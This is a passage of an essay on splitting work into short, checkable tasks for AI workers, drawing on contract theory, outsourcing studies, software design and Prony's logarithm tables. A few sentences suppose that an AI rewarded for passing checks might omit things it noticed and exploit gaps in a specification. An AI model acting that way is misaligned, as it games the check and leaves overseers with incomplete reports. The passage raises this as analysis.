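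Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that some teams of agents now worked, provided that only one agent wrote the code and the others gave advice. In his most surprising example, Cognition has a second agent review Devin's code, and it finds an average of two bugs per submission, 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it has no record of what the writer was doing, because it then has to work out what the program does from the code alone and can question instructions that the writer followed. Models also make worse decisions as the record they work from grows, so a reviewer with a short record catches more.

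This qualifies Yan's earlier advice to share everything. A worker who checks a result may do better with less background than the worker who produced it had, as long as somebody with the full picture decides which objections matter. In Cognition's system, the writing agent does that. Cognition reported these figures about a product it sells, without a controlled comparison.

Devin can now split a larger job among copies of itself, but Yan described problems that sound like those in CooperBench. The managing agent acts as if its helpers had all the information it has. Helpers don't pass on messages meant for one another unless developers work to make them do so. Yan also listed an unsolved problem, how to get one helper's discovery to the others whose work it changes, which is the problem the tram worker had with the water pipes.

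### When the worker knows more than the person

In the proposal, knowledge of the goal often lies with the person and knowledge of the field with the AI. Von Hippel described the same split in the design of custom computer chips. The customer knew what the chip was for and the manufacturer knew what its factory could make, so they sent expensive prototypes back and forth. Manufacturers later built their knowledge into design software, which let customers design and test chips themselves. Moving the manufacturer's knowledge was worthwhile because every customer needed it, while each customer's own requirements came up only once. By that logic, AI should supply its knowledge of the field to the person, who should keep making the decisions that depend on the goal.

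The person still has to know what to ask. Cognition tried letting a small, cheap model do the work and consult a stronger one when it got stuck, but the small model, SWE-1.5, was too weak to recognise when it needed help or what to ask for. Yan found it better to give the stronger model the full record, ask something as broad as "what should I do?", and let it raise points that nobody had asked about. Two strong models worked together well, but managing agents gave instructions that were too detailed, which did harm when the managing agents didn't know the code.

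When a person divides the work, a broad question such as "What should I do?" isn't a short, checkable task, because judging the answer takes knowledge that the person lacks. Narrow questions have answers the person can check, but they also keep the worker from pointing out that the person is asking the wrong question.

Kim and colleagues got more encouraging results from web-search teams that mixed strong and weak models. With models from all three companies they tested, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers also beat a team of only strong models, 0.42 to 0.32, but with OpenAI's and Google's models such mixed teams did worse than all-strong ones. A person who knows less than the workers may therefore be able to direct them, at least in work like searching the web, where the coordinator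 can compare an answer with the page it came from.

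## Incomplete specifications in outsourced software and contract research

The web-search agents could check an answer against the page it came from. Most work has no such page, so whoever assigns a task has to write down beforehand what will count as a good result. Claim 4 is that people can do this well enough that any work that passes the check is acceptable. Companies and governments have written tasks for outside workers for more than a century, and their experience is the longest test of the claim.

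A specification is *complete* if it can be satisfied and a person can use every result that satisfies it. Writing one is easier if the worker understands the purpose and wants to serve it, because the specification then only has to rule out honest mistakes. If the worker may be looking for the easiest way to pass, the specification has to rule out every useless result. The proposal can't rely on an AI's aims, so its specifications have to meet the stricter standard.

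### Why contracts have gaps

Until the 1980s, economists who modelled contracts assumed that the parties write down everything that could happen. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman began studying contracts that leave things out in 1983. His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine that has a contract to supply it for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can say at the start which will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs the mine less to dig but costs the plant more to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it. The plant can ask for better coal, but the mine can charge a great deal for it because bringing coal from elsewhere is expensive.

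The right coal was hard to describe when the parties signed the contract, though it was easy ten years later. Many tasks are similar, in that a requirement missing from the specification is obvious once somebody has seen the wrong result.

Grossman and Hart argued that when a contract leaves something out, the owner of the asset involved has the right to decide it, so the mine's owner chooses which coal to dig. If the plant buys the mine, it can order coal with less ash. But the mine's manager then needs permission to try her own ideas and may lose part of the gain from them, so she has less reason to look for any.

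Hart and two colleagues applied the theory to private prisons. The contracts specify food, hygiene, health care and education in detail, but they specify the use of force and the quality of guards much less. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking its contract. Hart and his colleagues thought the same reasoning made contractors suitable for collecting rubbish but not for policing.

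Under the proposal, the person can reject a result or write a new task, but the worker decides whatever a task leaves open. The early models also assume that both sides can see a gap in the contract once it matters, as when the plant knows that its coal has too much ash. A person who reads an AI's result may not notice that anything is missing, and then has no reason to reject it or write a new task.

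### Which parts of the theory need a conflict

The mine threatens to charge more only because its interests conflict with the plant's. A mine that wanted the plant to do well would send better coal when asked.

Conflict also matters in a later model by Hart and John Moore, in which sellers who feel short-changed do worse work while keeping to the contract. Suppose an item is worth 20 to the buyer. It usually costs the seller 10 to make, but with probability π it costs 16. The buyer can fix the price at 10 and go without when the cost is 16, or keep the right to choose a price between 10 and 16 later. With the flexible price, the buyer pays 16 when the cost is 16 and 10 when the cost is 10. In the second case, the seller resents not getting the other 6 and does damage worth a fraction θ of it. On average the buyer earns 10(1 − π) with the fixed price and (10 − 6θ)(1 − π) + 4π with the flexible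 one. If θ is one half, the fixed price is better whenever π is below about 43%. If θ is zero, the flexible price is always better. In laboratory tests with students, buyers often chose fixed prices and earned more from them.

In this model, it is better to leave matters open and decide them later when the worker bears no grudges. That suits a person who gives an AI one short task at a time.

Economists also objected that a clever contract could make up for its own gaps. In a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, the mine's manager states her cost, say 100. The plant can accept this or challenge it by claiming that the cost is 80. If challenged, she pays a large fine to a third party and may then sell the coal at 90. If her cost is 80, she gains by selling, which proves she lied, and the plant collects the fine. If her cost is 100, she refuses to sell, and the plant pays a fine. Neither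 side gains by lying. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a scheme, and he concluded that people aren't fully rational. The scheme would help the proposal little in any case, because the challenger must already know the true cost.

None of this solves the original problem, which is that nobody foresaw the ash. Even a willing worker still has to find out which coal is right, and may not know enough to ask.

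### Software projects with willing workers

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, tested how much of the trouble comes from conflict. They studied six projects that one German financial company had outsourced to Indian contractors, through 27 interviews with people on both sides. They rated each project on how much the contractor had to know about the company and on the company's extra costs, meaning the time and money it spent on writing requirements, teaching, coordinating and checking, on top of its payments to the contractor.

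| Project | Knowledge of the company needed | Company's extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
| New billing system for corporate customers | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payments system | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining customised American payments software | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintaining corporate customers' access to electronic payments | Medium | Low |
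| Building a web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The company's own people described the contractors' staff as motivated, and the researchers found little sign that extra checking was meant to prevent cheating. The software still fell short of expectations in five of the six projects, because the contractors' staff didn't understand what the company needed. In the sixth, two of the contractor's people had worked for the company before.

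The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that the business unit had forgotten. The company had planned for the contractor to do 60% of the work, but the contractor did about 30%. On the billing system, the project manager said the requirements had to be very precise and added, "So in the end, we have done most of the work." This is the standard objection to claim 2, here based on a client's direct experience.

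A client can teach the contractor about its business, or write instructions so detailed that the contractor doesn't need to understand the business. Detailed instructions worked tolerably for the web portal, which required little knowledge of the company. The company had to send its own people to India to help with the two hardest projects.

The contractors' staff also rarely said when they hadn't understood. On the current-account project, the manager found that the only way to discover misunderstandings was to have staff present their work. An AI can quickly do something similar by restating the task before it starts, but the reader still has to spot any errors in the restatement.

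The ratings come from interviews, because nobody at the company had recorded the hours, and Dibbern and colleagues compared outsourced projects only with each other, not with in-house work. Contractors also acted partly out of self-interest, moving experienced people to other clients and replacing them with beginners, so the company had to explain the same things again. But the study is good evidence that goodwill doesn't fill the gaps in a specification.

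### Three public failures

In October 2013 the American government opened HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, and most visitors couldn't use it. The Government Accountability Office found that officials had given contractors their orders before they knew which states the site would serve or how many people might enrol. Officials couldn't have specified these details at the time, because some states hadn't yet decided whether to run their own sites. The health department's inspector general put more of the blame on the lack of clear leadership.

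The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, software meant to replace paper files, in 2005. The Justice Department's inspector general listed poorly defined and slowly changing requirements among the causes, along with weak contracts and unrealistic schedules. The contractor complained to Congress that the FBI had worked by trial and error and expected to recognise what it wanted when it saw it. The contractor had an interest in blaming the FBI, but the two sides did disagree about which faults were errors and which were new requirements, as Hart's theory would predict.

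Boeing traditionally gave its suppliers detailed drawings, but for the 787 airliner it asked its main suppliers to design and build whole sections. The first sections arrived unfinished, Boeing's own workers had to complete them, and the first customer received its aircraft in 2011, more than three years late. By then Boeing had bought one supplier's South Carolina factory, much as the power plant in Hart's example might buy the mine that supplies it. Because unfinished sections are easy to detect, the 787 is better evidence about the suppliers' abilities and Boeing's supervision than about results that pass their checks and turn out useless.

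The reviews show that large organisations with lawyers, engineers and years to prepare still start work without knowing what they need. But officials investigate projects like these because they failed, so we can't tell from the reviews how often gaps in a specification cause a project to fail.

### What drug companies keep for themselves

Azoulay's *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* covers 6,826 clinical trials that 53 drug companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. Independent doctors treat the patients in these trials, and staff called monitors visit the doctors, check their forms against patient records and keep the trial moving. For each trial, a company can use its own monitors or hire a contractor's. Companies hired contractors for 17% of the trials overall, and the share rose from 7.7% to 22.9% over the period.

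The companies contracted out 33% of trials on pain and related conditions but 10% of cancer trials. Among the earliest safety trials, they contracted out 9% of those for cancer and 26% of those for other diseases. On average, 65% of the sites were academic hospitals in the trials the companies kept, compared with 45% in the trials they contracted out. Azoulay takes a high share of academic sites as a sign that a trial is meant to produce new ideas as well as clean data, and reports that the pattern holds when he allows for other explanations.

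A vice president at a biotechnology company gave an example of those ideas. A trial of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs was recruiting patients very slowly, and the team leader asked the monitors to find out why. They noticed that private clinics were far behind academic hospitals. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify, and hospitals could give them the result the same day, but clinics had to send samples away and wait several days. The team replaced the biopsy with a special kind of X-ray, and recruitment improved greatly.

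Checking forms against records would never have revealed why recruitment was slow. "Find out why recruitment is slow" is a good short task, because it would have led to the cause and its answer is easy to check. But somebody first has to notice that recruitment is slow and think it worth asking about, and in this case the people who found the cause were in touch with all the sites.

Azoulay attributes the companies' choices to incentives, not to gaps in the wording. Contractors base bonuses and promotions heavily on counts of the forms a monitor checks and the errors that slip through. Drug companies judge their own monitors subjectively, one project at a time. When two duties compete for a worker's attention and only one is easy to measure, strong rewards lead the worker to put more effort into that one. A manager who gave contractors a line-by-line list of duties told him, "Anything beyond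 the contract you do not get."

An AI earns no bonus, but if developers train it by rewarding results that pass a check, its position is closer to that of the contractor's monitor than the drug company's. Telling it to report anything unusual will do little if following that instruction doesn't help it pass the check. By this argument, an AI worker might leave out anything the check doesn't require, even when it has noticed something that matters.

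David Mowery, an economic historian, found a similar split in American manufacturing between 1900 and 1940. Firms bought routine, self-contained work such as materials testing from independent laboratories, but did most research tied to their own products in-house. Firms with their own laboratories also used contractors, and Mowery concluded that contract research supplemented in-house research but couldn't replace it. This is probably because a firm needs its own researchers to decide what to order and to judge the results, so it would be risky for clients to let those skills lapse.

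Researchers who studied how drug companies lose knowledge by outsourcing suggest remedies that conflict with dividing work into short, separate tasks. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical outsourcing a threat to biopharm innovation; study* (2011) reports their advice to share computer systems, reward openness and ensure enough technical and contextual understanding when hiring contractors, and adds that mixed teams and staff exchanges can help.

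### One missing sentence

Suppose a bank discovers that many customers appear twice in its records, and someone in the computing department writes this task: "Merge the duplicates. Afterwards, no two records may have the same name, date of birth and address, and every account must still belong to a customer." The task seems complete. The last condition even prevents a worker from deleting the extra records along with their accounts, and a program can check both conditions in seconds.

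The worker merges 20,000 pairs, and the result passes. But some customers had two records on purpose, one for their own money and one for money they held in trust for a child or an elderly relative. The bank can't use the merged records because nobody can tell whose money is whose. One more sentence would have prevented this: "Don't merge a record of money held for someone else with the customer's own record."

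A colleague who handles trusts would have known to write that sentence. The author had never heard of such records, and more careful wording would not have revealed them. But the author could have asked, "Why might one person have two records here?" Asking that takes no knowledge of trusts, and an AI would probably mention them in its answer, since they are common in banking.

The specification might not mention a practice specific to this bank, such as second records that a clerk opened in 1998 to get round a limit in the old software. If everyone who knew about it has left, as some had at the German company, there is nobody to ask. The data may still contain evidence of it, such as different tax codes on the two records. A worker could notice this and report it before merging anything, provided the author has told it to stop when a pair differs in an unexpected way. The author can write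 that instruction without knowing what the difference will be.

### Finding the specification by trial

A human contractor's first version may take a year. An AI could merge the bank's records in an afternoon, so the specification's author can check the result, add the missing sentence and try again. Programmers who keep files of instructions for coding assistants already work partly like this. Hart's coal example supports the approach, because people find it easier to describe what they want after seeing what they don't want. The Danish bakery that sent five versions of a cake to Britain relied on the same tendency.

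However, repeating a task until a result passes the check doesn't make that result more likely to be useful. Suppose 5% of attempts are useful, and the check passes all of these along with 10% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 useful and 95 useless results pass, so a result that passes has a 34% chance of being useful, however many attempts came before it.

The figure rises only when the author improves the check. If each new sentence stops half of the useless results that still get through, the chance that a passing result is useful goes from 34% to 51%, then 68%, then 81% after three sentences. To write each sentence, the author has to read a result that passed and recognise that it is useless, which takes time and knowledge however many attempts the AI supplies. Halving is optimistic if the worker is looking for the easiest way to pass, because it will move to a remaining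 gap after each new sentence.

Trial and error works best where people notice a bad result quickly and it does no harm. The bank can merge a copy of its records and ask people from several departments to look through a few hundred pairs. A drug company can't rerun a three-year trial to fix an omission in the protocol, and a city can't undo building the wrong tram line.

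## Conceptual integrity and the limits of dividing design work

A tram system can also turn out badly even when every task is fully specified and every result passes. Suppose five workers separately design the ticket machines, the phone app, the signs, the announcements and the printed map. The machines charge by zone and the app charges by distance. The signs name stops after streets, and the announcements use landmarks. Each part would work well in some city, but passengers in this one have to learn several systems. Claim 5 is that someone can join the results into a coherent whole, and here that would mean redoing most of them.

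Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s and then of their operating system, OS/360. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that the most important consideration in system design is *conceptual integrity*, which a system has when it follows one set of design ideas throughout. He would leave out a good feature if it didn't fit the rest of the design. His example was the cathedral at Reims. Most European cathedrals mix styles because later builders wanted to improve on earlier work, but at Reims eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep the design consistent.

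Brooks argued that each facility in an operating system saves users time when they describe a job to the computer, but takes time to learn and look up in the manuals. Users learn faster if every part follows the same ideas, and someone has to choose those ideas. He concluded that a design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds".

Brooks thought a large team could still divide the work of building the system if a few people controlled its *architecture*, the complete description of what the user sees. The *implementation* is how the system makes that happen. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned it can read a wristwatch or the clock on a church tower. IBM built about nine different computer models to one architecture, System/360.

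### Ten architects or 150 programmers

In the chapter *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, Brooks recalls the night he decided who would write the specifications for OS/360. The architecture manager had ten people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised that his 150 programmers could finish on time, with the architects coordinating. He said that if the architects wrote the specifications instead, his people would sit idle for ten months.

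Brooks chose the 150. They finished three months late with much worse specifications, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to the debugging. If all 150 worked on the specifications full-time, they used 15 times the labour the architects had asked for and took as long.

This evidence comes from one project, recalled by the person who made the decision, with no second version of OS/360 for comparison. Twenty years later, Brooks wrote that he was struck by how few of the book's propositions research had tested. He hadn't changed his mind, though. Softpanorama, a website about computing, quotes him as saying in 1995 that he had come to insist on a separate architect even for student teams of four.

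Brooks worried about leaving 150 programmers idle, but AI workers cost nothing while they wait, so someone using them can finish the architecture before handing out any tasks. Brooks's remedy also leaves the AI plenty to do, because he considered implementation as creative as architecture and thought that a system's performance for its price depended mostly on the implementers. A fixed architecture may even help the implementers. He cites a group at Cornell that built a compiler for the programming language PL/I without trying to improve the language, because arguing about it would have taken all their effort.

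### Two ways to divide an index program

Someone still has to divide the implementation. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, did this in two ways for a program that one good programmer could write in a week or two. The program takes a list of lines and moves the first word of each line to the end, again and again, so that every word gets a turn at the front. It then sorts all the versions alphabetically. From "Trams need wires" and "Wires cost money" it produces:

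- cost money Wires
- money Wires cost
- need wires Trams
- Trams need wires
- Wires cost money
- wires Trams need

The obvious division gives each step of the work its own module (reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing) and adds one that runs the others in order. Parnas reports that small experiments suggested most programmers would divide the program this way.

Parnas preferred to start from a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one to a module that hides it from the rest. Only a line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in the computer's memory. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five. For each of five decisions that might change, Parnas worked out which modules a programmer would have to edit.

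| Decision that changes | Division by step | Division by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a memory cell | Every module | Line storage |
| Recording where each shifted line starts, instead of storing it in full | Shifter, sorter, output | Shifter |
| Sorting the whole list in one go | Sorter, output | Sorter |

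Making all five changes requires at least 16 edits to modules in the division by step and five in the division by hidden decision. Dividing by hidden decision also lets programmers begin separate work much earlier. They have to agree on little more than the names of some functions and what information each one needs, whereas dividing by step requires them to design the layout of the shared tables together before anyone can start. Parnas also thought, in what he called a subjective judgment, that a person could understand the modules one at a time only in the division by hidden decision.

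Both divisions can in principle produce the same running program, so even perfect tests of the finished program can't show which one the workers used. The difference becomes apparent only when something has to change. This is a gap in claim 4 as well as claim 5, because checking what a program does can't detect a structure that will be hard to change later.

Listing the likely changes takes foresight, and even Parnas made what he called a design error in a program he had chosen for its simplicity. He specified the order in which the shifter must supply its lines, which the other modules didn't need to know. This ruled out a shifter that produces its lines already in alphabetical order and leaves the sorter with nothing to do.

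Even with a good division, a change that nobody listed can affect several modules. Suppose the publisher wants a page number beside each line. The input module has to read it, the line storage module has to keep it and the output module has to print it, so all three change even though each hides its own design decision properly. But listing likely changes takes a different kind of knowledge from solving the problem. A librarian who has used such indexes for years might predict the page numbers without being able to write any of the modules.

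Brooks had disagreed with Parnas about information hiding, but the anniversary edition of his book has a section headed "Parnas Was Right, and I Was Wrong about Information Hiding". This supports the proposal, since it means programmers can do good work without seeing each other's modules, though someone still has to decide what to hide.

### Fixing the rules first

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School called decisions of this kind *design rules*. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, they distinguish visible modules, which contain the rules, from hidden modules, whose designers must follow the rules but can otherwise do as they like because their choices don't affect anyone else's.

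Outsiders can evidently make parts that fit a system they didn't design, once someone who knows the whole system has set the rules. With its System/360, IBM wanted customers to be able to move to a larger computer without rewriting their software, so its designers set rules that every model had to follow. The connection points for devices such as disk drives were simple enough for other companies to copy, and those companies began selling compatible devices without IBM's permission. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems.

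Fixed rules also let a person choose among several attempts at each part. If AI workers make ten versions of each of five hidden modules, the person can pick the best version of each and get the best of 100,000 combinations from 50 modules. This requires a test that ranks versions of one module without the other four, just as the clicks let someone test each of the safe's dials separately.

The rules are hardest to write for new products. Making a table like the tram one for a real product means interviewing everyone involved about whose work they depend on, and people often don't realise what they depend on. The work must also be under way, because there are no dependencies to trace until there is a detailed design or a working prototype. Many companies skip this step and wait to discover the dependencies through errors. On The Innovation Show podcast, Baldwin argued that companies have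 to treat AI agents as modules and map their own workflows first, which most have never done.

### Too many pieces or too few

If nobody knows the right division, it matters which kind of mistake does less harm. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates a design with 30 yes-or-no decisions that belong in five groups of six. Most links between decisions fall inside a group, and a few connect neighbouring groups. Each decision has a score between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each combination of its own setting and the settings of the decisions that affect it. The design's performance is the average of these scores, so a random design scores about 0.5.

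The designers don't know about the five groups and split the decisions into some number of equal modules. In each round, every team picks one of its decisions at random and changes it if that would raise its own module's score. Each team therefore checks only its own part, like a worker whose task has its own test, whereas Marengo and Dosi's simulated agents kept a change only if the whole design improved.

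After 100 rounds, designs with the correct five modules scored 0.680 on average. Undivided designs scored 0.663 and rose slowly to 0.685 by round 1,000. Three or six modules did about as well as five. With 30 modules, one per decision, the average improved little after round 10 and eventually fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Over 100 rounds, leaving the design whole therefore lost about a tenth of the possible gain, while dividing it completely lost about three fifths.

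The sign and announcement teams illustrate why the finest division never settles. The signs use streets and the announcements use landmarks, and each team wants to match the other. Both switch in the same round, so the signs now use landmarks and the announcements use streets. Each team has improved its own part, given what it last saw, but the mismatch remains. The agents in the earlier simulations got stuck on a mediocre design when the division was too fine, whereas these teams can't hold on to a good one.

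Dividing too finely did less harm than dividing too little in one case, when simulated firms stopped adjusting their own designs and only copied better modules from each other. Firms that both copied and adjusted again lost more by dividing too finely. Ethiraj and Levinthal found it hard to think of real firms that only copy, but a person who asks AI for ten versions of each module, picks the best and never adjusts it would come fairly close.

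Every module in the simulation had the same number of decisions, and the modules followed the true order of the groups, so the simulation tested the number of pieces but hardly tested what happens when decisions are put in the wrong pieces. Still, the result, that it is better to make slightly too few cuts when unsure, fits an economic model that Libgober (2026) presents, without data, in *Organization Design for Complex Worlds*. In the model, a headquarters has limited attention, and larger teams cope better with variation it can't attend to. The best team size falls as the headquarters can attend to more. A single person who supervises many AI workers has very limited attention, which is a reason to give them larger pieces.

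### A chip that didn't fit

Ethiraj and Levinthal took their example from a press account of Intel's Itanium chip. As many as 500 engineers worked on it, in groups that each designed one module without knowing exactly how the modules would fit together. When the project's leaders first put the modules together in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The groups tried to make their modules smaller, but the modules kept growing as the engineers refined them. Intel then switched to a manufacturing process that shrank every wire and transistor, which delayed the project by a few months.

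The engineers then looked for the slowest signals, which set the speed of the whole chip, and made small changes to speed them up. Many of these changes upset the timing in other modules, and one change could force several hundred people to rework their designs.

The area of the chip differs from the interfaces in the tram table because it links every module at once. A decomposer can handle it by giving each group a fixed area at the start, but someone has to estimate how much each module will need before anyone has designed one. The same is true of the weight of an aircraft, the length of a report or the budget of a tram line. Good estimates usually come from people who have built something similar.

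### Designs that copy the organisation

When a project's leaders assign groups to modules, they also decide who talks to whom. Conway (1968), in *How do committees invent?*, argued that an organisation's designs copy its communication structure. Two parts can work together in a subtle way only if their designers can discuss it, so any way of organising a team rules out some designs before the work starts, which is why Conway concluded that no design group can be both organised and unbiased.

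In the proposal, the list of tasks defines the structure of the organisation. If every AI worker reports to one person and none talks to another, they can only produce designs whose parts barely interact, or interact in ways that this person has thought of. Whoever writes the list therefore makes design decisions, perhaps without noticing.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis, and the name "Conway's law" comes from Brooks, who cited it. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed the research and point out that the law in its general form predicts that organisation and design will match, but not which causes the other. With System/360, the design came first and companies then formed around its modules. At Intel, the leaders assigned groups to modules, so a match between groups and modules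 would not be evidence for the law.

The direction matters less for AI workers, because a person can rearrange them in a minute once the design calls for it. Companies are much harder to rearrange. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied the makers of machines that align the patterns on computer chips, an industry that went through several changes in how the parts of the product fit together. Such changes leave the parts themselves much as they were, but make a firm's knowledge of how to combine them useless. Established firms find this loss hard to recognise and correct. On the podcast with Baldwin, Clark gave the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car from a company used to large ones. It shook itself apart on the test track because decades of unwritten knowledge about fitting the parts of a big car together no longer applied.

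Reusing last year's division of the work for this year's project carries the same risk. Each worker may do its part as well as before, but the parts may no longer fit together as they did, and checking each part separately won't reveal this.

### The theory in the makers' heads

General Motors could have written down more of what its engineers knew, but Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought that the most important part of such knowledge can't be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a *theory* in the programmers' heads, and that the program and its documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain which part of the world each piece of the program deals with and why the piece is as it is, and can see how to fit in a new requirement.

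His best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from group A. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, ignoring built-in facilities that the documents discussed at length. Members of group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

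Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He held that nobody can revive it from documents alone, and advised new teams to throw away the old program text and start again. By this standard, a program is dead from the start if short-lived AI workers write it for a person who reads only the test results, because nobody who remains has its theory.

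He told two stories from his own experience or from people directly involved, and neither is a controlled comparison of teams. Still, group A needed only moments to judge a proposal that had taken group B much longer, so a person who has the theory can review a worker's changes quickly. But only group A could make that judgment. A short checkable task is supposed to need less skill to check than to do, and reviewing changes to a design does not meet that condition.

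### Whether a written architecture is enough for AI

AI has weakened a premise of Naur's argument that documents can't pass on a theory. To extend a program well, a programmer has to see which existing facility resembles the new requirement, and Naur argued that nobody can express this kind of similarity as rules, any more than they can for faces or tunes. But AI models have learned to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without written rules. A model that has seen thousands of compilers might therefore rebuild much of group A's theory from the code, though it couldn't recover an intention that left no trace in the code or the documents.

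Recent work with coding agents gives some support to each side. Cognition's reviewing agent does well when it sees only the finished code, so some understanding can be recovered from the text. But the CooperBench agents whose written agreement covered line ranges and not values had left out the one idea both parts depended on.

Both results concern a single submission or a single merge, while the damage Naur described built up over many changes. Measuring it in AI-written code takes a long series of changes to the same program, each by a worker who doesn't remember the earlier ones. Researchers could count, as Parnas did, how many modules each change touches. If the hundredth change touches many more than the tenth, the structure is decaying, even if every test has passed. This is urgent because, if decay depends on the number of changes and not on time, AI workers that make changes 20 times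 as fast would do ten years' damage in six months.

Parnas's modules suggest that a written architecture should be enough when a change stays inside one module. Someone changing how the program stores lines, for example, needs to understand only the module that stores them and its interface. A requirement that cuts across modules, like the page numbers or group B's larger language, needs someone who understands the whole program. Software can flag many of these requirements by reporting every change that touches several modules or creates a new link between two of them. It won't flag a patch inside one module that duplicates a facility in another, which is close to what group B proposed.

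AI also makes it much easier to follow Naur's advice and write a program afresh when its structure has decayed. But the new version needs a specification, and the old program may be the only record of what the new one should do. At the German company, a worker that wrote a new account system from the current documents would leave out the rules the business unit had forgotten, and the new system would pass every check the company knew how to write.

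## Large science projects and the people who held the parts together

Naur thought a program can be maintained properly only while somebody has its theory, meaning an understanding of how it works and why it was built that way. Several of the largest scientific projects gave most of their workers no such understanding of the whole and relied on a few people who had it.

### Logarithms made like pins

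In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate the most extensive tables of sines and logarithms anyone had attempted, with a staff who mostly needed only to add and subtract. France was adopting decimal measures, and dividing the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90 had made the old trigonometric tables useless. Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, told the French Academy of Sciences in 1824 that he couldn't have lived long enough to finish the job by the usual methods. Then he opened a second-hand copy of Adam Smith at the passage on the pin factory, where each worker does one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. (Observatories and nautical almanacs had been dividing up calculations long before this, as the historian Lorraine Daston points out.)

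By his account, four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out starting numbers, which they wrote at the top of each sheet. Everyone else filled in the rest of the sheet by adding and subtracting.

The method is easiest to see with cubes.

| Number | Cube | 1st difference | 2nd difference | 3rd difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
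| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | 6 |

Each first difference is the gap between one cube and the next, each second difference is the gap between consecutive first differences, and so on. The third difference is always 6, so someone who receives only the top line can produce the rest by adding each entry to its right-hand neighbour to get the entry below. For example, 8 + 19 gives 27.

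Logarithms have a difference that is close enough to constant over a short stretch, but none that is exactly constant, so the calculators worked out a new starting line from the formulas, usually every 200 numbers. Prony said formulas supplied at most 1% of the 2.3 million numbers, and additions and subtractions supplied the rest.

Each stretch ended where the next began, so someone could compare an adder's last line with the next starting line. Most slips show up there because they carry into every later line. If an adder writes 38 instead of 37 in the table above, the fourth cube comes out as 65 and the fifth as 127. Two teams also each did all the work separately.

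This is close to an ideal short, checkable task because one comparison tests 200 lines, the adder doesn't need to know anything about logarithms, and joining the results only requires putting the sheets in order.

### What the instructions left out

Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, checked the manuscripts and payrolls and found that the project was messier than the usual account. Prony put the number of adders at 70 or 80 in 1824 and at 150 to 200 in 1832. Judging by the payrolls, there were never more than 20 or 25. Roegel also isn't sure how much of the story that Adam Smith's pin factory inspired Prony is true, since Prony's first report, in 1801, didn't mention Smith.

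The two copies of the tables were nearly identical, mistakes included. When the teams disagreed, one of them seems to have redone its sheet until the two matched, which made the copies consistent without making them right. Roegel also quotes a nineteenth-century writer, Dionysius Lardner, who had heard that three or more people working separately sometimes gave Prony the same wrong number. A second worker who uses the same method may repeat the first one's error, as may five copies of one AI model. *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, a note that Cambridge University Press put online in 2014, describes tables made with a better safeguard. The logarithm of each prime number was calculated twice, from two different sets of other primes.

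The adders' instructions also didn't clearly specify how to round. The differences had more decimal places than the logarithms, so an adder could either round at every step or carry an extra digit. Prony wanted 12 correct decimals, which allows an error of 50 units in the 14th place. In Roegel's reconstruction of the stretch from 199,400 to 199,600, rounding at every step leaves an error of 60 units at the end, and carrying the extra digit leaves an error of 3, so one more sentence of instruction would have been enough to keep this stretch within the limit. The manuscripts use both methods, without a clear rule, and Roegel suspects that some workers chose the better one on their own.

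Prony valued the opposite quality, saying that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people of "the most limited intelligence", who worked almost like machines. Nobody else seems to have recorded this, and his head counts are a reason to be cautious about his memory.

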